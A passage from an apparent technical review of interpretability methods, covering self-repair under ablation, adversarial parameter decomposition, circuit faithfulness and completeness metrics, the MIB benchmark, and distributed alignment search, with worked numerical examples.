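| Backup (B) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

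In both models, P has a direct effect of 10 and ablating it lowers the logit by 3, so the self-repair is 7. In the erasure model, P's net contribution is 3, so the ablation measures it correctly. In the backup model, P supplies the whole answer, but the ablation misses most of its contribution. Ablating only the later component distinguishes the two models, because it raises the logit in the erasure model and doesn't change it in the backup model.

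### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

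Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied so much between tokens that ablating the same head could cause a large loss on one token and an improvement on another. They concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

They traced part of it to LayerNorm, the rescaling step that divides the running vector by a number roughly proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, a head with no later components to influence has the effect

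Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

For example, if a logit is 20, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.40 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11. The 2% change in scale hides nearly four fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

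They also found erasure in individual neurons. In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible often differed between prompts.

They think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually rank near the top even when their measured effect is heavily reduced. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, particularly on narrow tasks where self-repair can be complete.

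### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that self-repair does have a single explanation. They say the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, and the ablation only changes the signal they receive.

Their experiments use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. The model must answer "True" or "False". Suppose a neuron that helps it decide has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and d = a′ − a the difference between them. Setting the neuron to any value v is then a *dose*

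λ = 2(m − v) / d

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about which statement the model has read. At λ = −1 it has its partner's value, so it indicates the wrong statement.

If a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, mean ablation sets it to 5, which is a dose of 0. Resampling gives a dose of 1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement the replacement comes from. Zero ablation gives a dose of −5 on true statements and +5 on false ones. It is meant to remove the signal, but it sends later layers a strongly exaggerated "false" signal on every input.

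Real neurons have different values on different pairs, so even mean ablation gives uneven doses. In the experiments, its doses averaged about zero but reached a size of 5.1 on individual pairs where the neuron's two values were close together.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component contributes to the verdict at each dose. They held the first neuron at dose λ, replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. The contribution E followed roughly a straight line:

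E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes through other routes, and γ is how strongly it responds to the first neuron's signal. A component is a *counterweight* if its γ is negative and a *relay* if its γ is positive.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model, where the dose λ is 1, it contributes −2, against the right answer. When an ablation reduces λ to 0, it contributes +1. The contribution changes sign because the ablation removes the signal that the component was counteracting, while γ stays at −3. Someone who compares only the two contributions may wrongly conclude that the component has become active as a replacement.

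A counterweight can also support the right answer in the intact model. With own = 5 and γ = −3, it contributes 2 normally and 5 after the ablation, so it would look like a backup head that already contributed a little before the ablation.

### Evidence for the dose account

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Before running any ablations, they used the weights alone to select directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping their activations for the partner's values cut the margin by between 52.7% (Llama) and 56.6% (Mistral). But a swap reverses the neurons' signal, so if the response is roughly linear, removing the signal would cut the margin by only about half as much.

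Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues say this ratio is specific to the directions they selected, so it doesn't show how common counterweights are in a model as a whole.

They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The out-of-sample R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the four models. This is good evidence against a component that switches on only when the signal drops below some threshold. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because the new doses lay between the fitted ones and another smooth curve might predict the contributions there equally well. The count of 68 doesn't establish that the lines are straight either, since it depends only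 on their having a slope.

The account also fits IOI, the task where self-repair first appeared. Of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small that the experiment could test, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate may be right for their experiments, because deleting an activation often shortens the running vector, while swapping it for its partner's value may not.

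The main experiments cover one task and one answer position, and the linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results don't rule out a component that is unresponsive in the intact model and switches on only after an ablation. If someone found such a true backup, it would contradict their account there. The single explanation is a conjecture for the Hydra effect and other cases outside their experiments.

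If the compensation explanation is right, many small ablation effects accurately measure a component's net contribution but are still misleading about what the component does, because a strong signal and a strong opposing effect can nearly cancel.

### Where the optimal constant falls

Ahmad and colleagues cite optimal ablation but don't calculate its dose. Their formula applies to any fixed value, so the optimal constant a* gives a dose of 2(m − a*)/d, which varies from pair to pair. The two statements in a pair receive doses of equal size and opposite sign. If a* is close to the component's mean, most of these doses will be small.

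The doses can be large if the search leaves the natural range. In the made-up model where a constant of −1 switched the computation to a spare component, the normal activations were 0 and 1, so the doses are 3 and −3, far outside the range where the law holds. Reporting the doses alongside Δ_opt would help reveal such cases.

Components that compensate for an ablation respond to the optimal constant just as they do to any other constant. A search for the constant with the lowest loss will tend to select values at which these components offset more of the harm.

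### Requiring every ablation to be harmless

One response is to call a part unimportant only if no permitted ablation of it does harm. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) built this test into a method for splitting up a model's weights in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a worst-case successor called adversarial parameter decomposition.

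Both methods write each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*. A subcomponent is a very simple matrix that reads one direction in activation space and writes to one other. For every input, a separate network predicts each subcomponent's *causal importance* g, a number between 0 and 1. The methods then multiply the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0, the mask can have any value from 0 (complete removal) to 1 (no change). The model's output should stay nearly the same for every combination of r values.

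It would be easier to remove all the supposedly unimportant parts together and check the output once, but that can miss parts whose effects cancel out. Two small cases show the difference.

| | Change if A is removed | Change if B is removed | Change if both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 5 and B subtracts 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Either part alone gives the answer | 0 | 0 | Answer lost |

In the first case, the single check would let us call both parts unimportant, although each changes the output by 5. If we test every combination, we have to mark both as important. In the second case, which has the same structure as the max(A, B) model, ablating one part at a time shows no effect. Testing every combination forces us to mark at least one part as important, but it doesn't determine which. The method favors short lists of important parts, so it may mark only one, although both are equally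 capable.

The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that explains nothing. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every training text, with each set reproducing the model's output on its own text and counting as unimportant on all others. Keeping only the important set would then match the model's output on every training text, but the decomposition would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. It fails the stricter test because the other texts' weights interfere with the output whenever the masks leave them in.

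### Random and adversarial masks

Nobody can try every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw the r values at random during training. They also penalize high importances. Without that penalty, the method could mark every subcomponent as important, so nothing would be ablated and the output would match perfectly.

Random masks measure typical harm, which can be far below the worst case. Suppose 200 unused parts each add noise to the output, +0.1 for half and −0.1 for the rest, so that the noise cancels. Random masks would typically shift the output by about 0.4. Removing only the 100 negative parts would shift it by 10.

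*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the r values step by step to make the output as different as possible. The training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep this worst case small:

adversarial loss = max over r of KL(intact output ‖ masked output)

The Goodfire team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. With random masks, the KL divergence from the original model was about 0.24. The divergence was much higher when an adversary chose the masks, and it kept rising as the adversary took more steps.

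| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 320 steps, the adversary makes the masked model assign almost no probability to the tokens the original model predicts, by ablating only subcomponents that the method had marked as less than fully important.

### How much robustness is enough

The Goodfire team argues that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits it isn't using on a given input still contribute a little noise. An unrestricted adversary could choose ablations that make this noise add up, as in the example with 200 parts, and force the method to mark every circuit as important. The description of the model would become much longer to cover ablations that almost nobody would perform. The team suggests asking which ablations people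 will want to use when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs.

They concede that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They also say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

Noise doesn't fully explain the result at 320 steps. To stop the adversary from exploiting the noise on one text, the team made it use the same r values for all 128 texts in a batch. The output still broke down across the batch, which looks more like a systematic flaw in the decomposition than noise. The team calls the method less robust than they would like and expects that substantially better results are possible.

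### Is the adversarial score fitted to itself?

The paper lists the adversarial loss and the number of subcomponents needed on each input as its two most important measures of quality. Training pushes both down, so good values would mainly confirm that the optimization worked.

However, the evaluation starts a fresh adversary and gives it more steps than it had in training, in case training had only worked against an adversary that was stuck. The method can therefore fail the evaluation, and at 160 steps it clearly did. This makes the score more informative than one that guarantees success for a method trained on it.

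The figure also depends on the strength of the adversary. For the same decomposition, someone who stopped at 20 steps would report 0.83, and someone who continued to 320 would report 40.2. A weak adversary makes the method look better, so the figure means little without the number of steps and the limits on the adversary.

There is little evidence from outside the training objective. In one test, the researchers changed what a single subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, which suggests that they understood the subcomponent's role. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers describe the edit as cherry-picked.

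### Reporting the least and greatest effect

Reporting both the smallest and largest possible effects of ablating a part avoids having to choose between them. The smallest can hide the contribution of a working part, and the largest can make a trivial part look essential.

The range can cover the effects of different replacement values for one component. Those values need a limit, because a large enough value in almost any connected component will ruin the output. An obvious limit is to use only the component's natural activations. The made-up neuron with activations of 9 and 11 then has an effect between 1 and 2, which excludes the much larger effect of zero ablation. In the max(A, B) model, A has an effect between 0 and 0.5. The 0.5 shows that A is still connected to the output, even though a constant can replace it. A component that later layers ignore would have a range of 0 to 0.

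The range can also include a component's effects when other components are missing. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) ablated three primary name movers, eight backup name movers and two negative name movers from the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, both as separate groups and together. Ablating the primary heads lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. Ablating both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum. Subtracting one group's separate effect from the joint effect gives the other group's effect when the first is already missing.

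| Group ablated | Other group | Effect with the other group intact | Effect with the other group ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Backup | 0.463 | 1.519 |
| Backup | Primary | 0.350 | 1.406 |
| Primary | Negative | 0.304 | 2.134 |
| Negative | Primary | −2.270 | −0.440 |

The first two rows come from one sentence template, and the last two are averages over eight sets of prompts with mean ablation. A negative effect means the ablation favored the correct name.

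The negative heads normally cancel much of what the primary heads write, so the primary heads matter about seven times as much when the negative heads are missing. Erramilli's figures imply that, with zero ablation, removing the primary heads alone slightly raised the logit difference, by about 0.12. Anyone relying on that result alone would conclude that the heads responsible for copying the right name make the model worse at predicting it.

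These interactions also help predict the effect of ablating new combinations of heads. In Erramilli's tests, a model that added up separate effects for each group reached an R² of 0.752. Letting the primary and negative groups interact raised it to 0.887, while letting the primary and backup groups interact raised it only to 0.774. The negative heads distort the single-group results more than the backup heads do, although the backup heads are the best-known case of self-repair on this task.

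GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which is far too many to test every combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by first ablating a known group, then looking for components whose removal now does more harm than before. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to an incomplete IOI circuit reduced the mismatch between how the circuit and the full model responded to ablation from 0.47 to 0.24. The procedure used no labels for the known backup heads.

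A published range will usually be too narrow, because searches that stop early overestimate the harm from the least harmful ablation and underestimate the harm from the most harmful one. Unlike a margin of error, the range won't shrink with more data if the component's effect depends on the rest of the model.

Some behaviors may not need a range over combinations of components. When Erramilli studied how Qwen-2.5-7B refuses requests, adding up the components' separate effects predicted the effects of new combinations with an R² of 0.983 after a simple calibration. Allowing pairs of components to interact did not detectably improve the predictions.

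## Scoring a circuit by what survives when the rest is removed

Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping it, ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of the model's behavior remains. When a single component is ablated, a replacement value that does little harm makes that component look unimportant. In a circuit test, the same value makes the circuit look like a better explanation, because the ablated model still works.

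### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Circuit faithfulness* is the share of the model's behavior that remains. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the formula

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where m is a measure of performance such as logit difference, M is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the logit difference is 4 for the intact model, 1 with everything ablated and 3.4 with only the circuit left, f is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

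*Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that faithfulness exceeds 1 when the parts outside the circuit suppress the right answer on balance, so that ablating them strengthens it. A score of 1 matches the full model, so 1.3 is as far from the model's behavior as 0.7.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that omits the fully ablated model. Their 26-head circuit for IOI had a logit difference 0.46 below the intact model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

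The whole model counts as a perfectly faithful circuit, because nothing is left to ablate. A high faithfulness score therefore means little unless the circuit is small.

Faithfulness also can't reveal what a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing one route is perfectly faithful but describes half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added *completeness*. For every set K of parts in the circuit, removing K should leave the circuit and the model with similar performance:

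| F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) | should be small

Here F is the average logit difference. If K is the entire first route, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still has its second route, so their values of F differ greatly.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small differences. A greedy search, which built K one part at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full circuit, but testing random sets easily revealed that it was incomplete.

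Later papers often use a completeness test that takes less compute, which ablates the circuit itself and checks that performance collapses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also ablates the circuit, partly because the original test can be unreliable when it samples too few sets K. But ablating the circuit can fail to reveal a missing route. If both routes start from one shared component and the circuit includes it, the ablation disables both routes, so performance collapses even though the circuit omits one of them.

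A collapse also doesn't show that the circuit is specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of attention heads and MLPs across six tasks and five models. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different discovery method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs.

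*Minimality* requires every part of a circuit to make a difference. A backup head may have no effect until another head is missing, so for each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K of other heads whose removal exposes that head's contribution. With K removed, also removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for every head in their circuit.

### Why a gentle ablation flatters a circuit

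The proof that no total ablation does less harm than the best constant also applies to groups of components. It holds whether the circuit is right, wrong or random, so a smaller gap is not evidence that the circuit is right.

A made-up model outputs P + Q, where P is 1 or 3, Q is 7 or 9, and the two vary independently. Each accounts for half of the variation in the output. The table gives the average squared change in the output for each circuit.

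| Circuit | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 65 | 1 | 2 |
| Q only | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 102 | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation makes Q look like a much better circuit than P, only because Q has a larger average. Resampling doubles every gap compared with mean ablation, but under both methods P and Q each remove half of the empty circuit's gap. Comparing with the fully ablated model, as the formula for f does, can therefore correct for how harsh an ablation is.

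Experiments on real models also suggest that an easy test can favor poor circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, activation patching made good scores much easier to get, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. Mean ablation gave more complete circuits.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much the 87% for the IOI circuit depends on the particular test that produced it. They compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two matched in every respect.

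Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges (connections between two components) but tested it by ablating nodes (whole components). When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

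Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the ablated model preferred the wrong name. The median was well over 100% for edge ablation at specific token positions, the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. This test removes more of the model than node ablation does but gives a higher score, probably because it cuts connections that suppress the right answer.

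The score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Their circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

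Knowing the right answer doesn't settle which test to use. Miller and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". In its transformer, one edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

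Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth and concluded that three discovery algorithms, all based on resampling, could not fully recover it. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the ground truth and applied all three algorithms to edges, each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit is scored on. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given.

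### What has followed

Some researchers now check for this sensitivity. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Miller and colleagues and measures the effects of fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching them in two directions.

The scores are still unstable. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.42 on variants of IOI. One circuit, found using sentences that mention the right name first, scored −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences that mention it second.

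*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of testing components instead of edges. The study extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then tested the edges the circuits shared. Keeping only those edges gave accuracies of 0.12 to 0.62. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components, as most studies do, gave 0.51 to 0.99. The difference was largest, at 0.85, in the largest model. The more permissive test gave the higher score here, but the stricter edge test did on IOI.

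Makou and colleagues also found that very different circuits can perform the same task. Some pairs of circuits extracted from the same kind of input shared as few as 21% of their edges, yet each circuit did about as well on the other's test data as on its own. All 75 circuits beat 100 random circuits of the same size. A good faithfulness score can therefore be evidence that a circuit is sufficient without showing that it is the only one.

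### How often the conclusion changes

In August 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Pravin Mahale, measured how much these choices affect what a researcher would conclude. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run and took every option from published code. The study covered 15,840 combinations of seven choices, including the discovery method, the ablation, the metric and the prompts. For 7,561 of them, the procedure found a circuit that passed its threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and location in the model, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

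Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behavior is in a large circuit in the early layers (41.1%), and the next most common was that it is in a small circuit in the late layers (28.5%). When the metric was the same, 59.4% of pairs still differed.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. However, this measure is low whenever circuits differ greatly in size. If a circuit of 10 edges lies inside one of 10,000, the overlap is 0.1%. Circuits of both sizes were common in the study.

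Circuit size also affected the main result. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42% of pairs of random ones, so the discovered circuits were more stable than chance. Before size was matched, random circuits had looked more stable, because any random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs and always produces the same statement.

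Makou and colleagues' finding suggests a milder reading, in which the discovery methods pick different but interchangeable circuits. Mahale tested this by checking which sentences each circuit completed correctly, and found that the circuits agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues varied the inputs with a fixed method, while Mahale also varied the method.

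The exact percentages depend on which combinations survived. Nearly every circuit passed under one lenient metric, which supplied 52% of the surviving cases. The study covers only GPT-2 small and IOI, and it leaves out optimal ablation because the software it used doesn't offer that method.

### Circuits found with optimal ablation

Li and Janson used optimal ablation to search for circuits as well as to test them. They divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 edges and gave each one a probability of belonging to the circuit. Their search method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), repeatedly blends real activations with replacement values in random proportions. It uses gradients to estimate which edges affect the loss, then adjusts the probabilities while penalizing the number of edges. For optimal ablation, the replacement values are constants, and UGS adjusts them at the same time.

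Li and Janson ran the search on IOI separately for each type of ablation. At 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, the Δ of the circuit with fitted constants was 32% lower than that of the best circuit for counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the best for mean ablation and 88% lower than the best for resample ablation. They conclude that small circuits explain much more of the model's behavior than earlier methods suggested.

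Some of this advantage is expected, since the search chose both the edges and the constants to minimize Δ, which was also the score. But the proof doesn't guarantee these results, because it doesn't cover counterfactual ablation. It also doesn't guarantee a win over mean ablation here, because Li and Janson restricted optimal ablation to a single constant per component for all token positions, while allowing mean ablation a separate value for most positions.

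The comparison is still between raw gaps. A gentler ablation also shrinks the gap for an empty circuit, so a 62% smaller gap doesn't mean the circuit accounts for more of the model's behavior. A fairer comparison would test all four circuits with an ablation that none of the searches used.

### The argument from hand-made circuits

Li and Janson also compare circuits found under each ablation with circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand, an argument that doesn't assume a lower Δ is better. The hand-made circuits were for IOI and for Greater-Than, where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a Δ 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, even circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made ones had a Δ 84–85%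 lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than.

The hand-made IOI circuit's gap was about 1.4 times the best circuit's under optimal ablation and more than six times under the other ablation methods. Li and Janson reason that the hand-made circuits arguably contain the important components because they came from careful study. If so, a good score should rate them close to the best circuits, as optimal ablation does.

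Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit using patching and mean ablation, which counts in the argument's favor. If the hand-made circuit had merely reflected the assumptions of its method, it should have looked good under those ablations.

But the argument holds only if the hand-made circuits are nearly right, and the evidence for that is mixed. The IOI circuit failed the greedy completeness test, and Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work. If the circuit omits important parts, the ablations that score it far from the best are correct, and optimal ablation hides the omission by supplying helpful constants.

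Hand-made circuits could also score close to the best because most circuits score about the same. Random circuits scored far worse in Li and Janson's test, but they are easy to reject. A harder test would swap one important head in a good circuit for an irrelevant one and check whether the score gets clearly worse.

To make the argument work, we would need to know from another source which edges the model uses for the task. We would also need to decide whether edges that carry only constant information count, because the compiled programs show that the right circuit can depend on that decision.

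### A benchmark with one known circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark that fixes the test so that researchers can compare discovery methods. It covers four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, and models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method proposes circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The benchmark calculates f for each and plots it against size. One score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and the line at f = 1:

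CMD = ∫₀¹ | 1 − f(C_k) | dk

Here k is the proportion of edges in the circuit. The best possible score is 0. Values of f above and below 1 both count as errors, and a method gains nothing by proposing the whole model, because every method gets the same result at that size. However, researchers usually want circuits with fewer than a tenth of the edges, and these make up only a tenth of the curve's width.

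Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to carry out IOI with a circuit they had specified, which let them check whether a method ranks the true circuit's edges above the others. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing averages 0.5.

Several of the methods use edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge instead of ablating the edges one by one.

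| Discovery method | CMD, GPT-2 small on IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 on IOI | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each edge, counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| UGS, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

On GPT-2 small, optimal ablation does about as well as mean ablation and ten times worse than counterfactual ablation. But the benchmark calculates every CMD using counterfactual ablation, so methods that search with counterfactual ablation are scored with the same technique they used to find the circuit. Mueller and colleagues say they expected these methods to score best because their search more closely resembles the evaluation. They add that counterfactual ablation more precisely locates the distinction each pair of inputs captures,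 which would be a real advantage.

The known circuit gives more independent evidence, and on it EAP does slightly better with mean or optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation. A difference of about 0.04 on one specially trained model is weak evidence that either is better, but it doesn't support the large advantage that counterfactual ablation has on GPT-2 small.

Ablating each edge separately gets the best CMD on GPT-2 small but does worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly there because they ran it on fewer examples, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. An excellent score on one model therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will find the right edges in another.

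The benchmark also doesn't test optimal ablation as Li and Janson proposed it. To save computing time, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants first and then used them in EAP. Li and Janson had argued that EAP doesn't suit optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit. The benchmark includes UGS, but with counterfactual ablation. Running UGS with jointly fitted constants on the model with the known circuit would test Li and Janson's claim much more directly than comparing values of Δ.

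## Interventions trained to produce the expected answer

A circuit identifies which parts of a model carry out a task, but not what each part represents. To test a claim such as "this layer records which name came first", researchers replace part of an activation and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. They often train the intervention to produce the predicted change, then judge it by how often the change occurs.

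### Swapping part of an activation

The basic tool is activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably carries information about the landmark.

A whole activation usually carries many kinds of information, so a patch can also replace its value along a single direction. If a is the activation from the other input, b is the activation to be changed and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

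b_patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

This gives b the same value as a along v and changes nothing else.

Finding v is the hard part. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network to show why searching single neurons can fail. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The output is "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8.

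Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we want to change the first to 1. If we copy the first neuron's activation from a run where both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". If we undo the rotation, change the first value to 1 and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes "true".

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds the rotation by training:

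1. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that might explain the model. For IOI, it might record whether the repeated name comes first or second, then output the name in the other position.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher uses the algorithm to work out what the answer should be if that record came from the other input.
3. An optimizer makes the same swap inside the model and adjusts the direction to make the predicted answer more probable. The model's weights stay fixed.
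4. The researcher tests the trained direction on new pairs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

A variable may need more than one direction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect IIA means every intervention tested has the same effect in the algorithm and the model. Even then, the algorithm can misdescribe what the model represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA with a variable for whether one word entails another (for example, "dog" entails "mammal"). Further analysis showed that the swapped part of the activation held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

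### Where the search is fitted to its score

If c is the answer that the algorithm predicts after a swap, DAS trains the direction to minimize

loss = − average of log p(c after the swap)

The score is then

IIA = share of swaps after which c is the model's answer

The training loss and IIA use the same kind of swap, the same model and the same predictions. The loss depends on the probability of c and IIA only on whether c ranks first, but a direction with a low loss will usually have a high IIA. A high IIA therefore shows that the search found a way to produce the predicted answers, but not that the model normally produces its answers that way.

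The risk here is that the search creates an effect, whereas with optimal ablation it can hide one. A swap that does nothing gets a poor IIA whenever the answer should change, so the search favors swaps that change the output.

Testing a direction on new inputs can show whether it is overfit to the training examples, but not whether it works through a pathway the model never normally uses, because that pathway may work just as well on new inputs.

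### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed such a case with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, which has no connection to the output.
- h₂ = 0 on every input, although the output would change if it had another value.
- h₃ = x, which carries the signal.

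The output is 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose x is 1 and we patch in activations from a run where x is 5. Patching h₁ alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching h₂ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But we can patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and the patch adds half of that difference to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

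The patch has the same effect as replacing h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal, without changing h₃. It uses a *disconnected* direction to detect the difference between the inputs and a *dormant* one to change the output.

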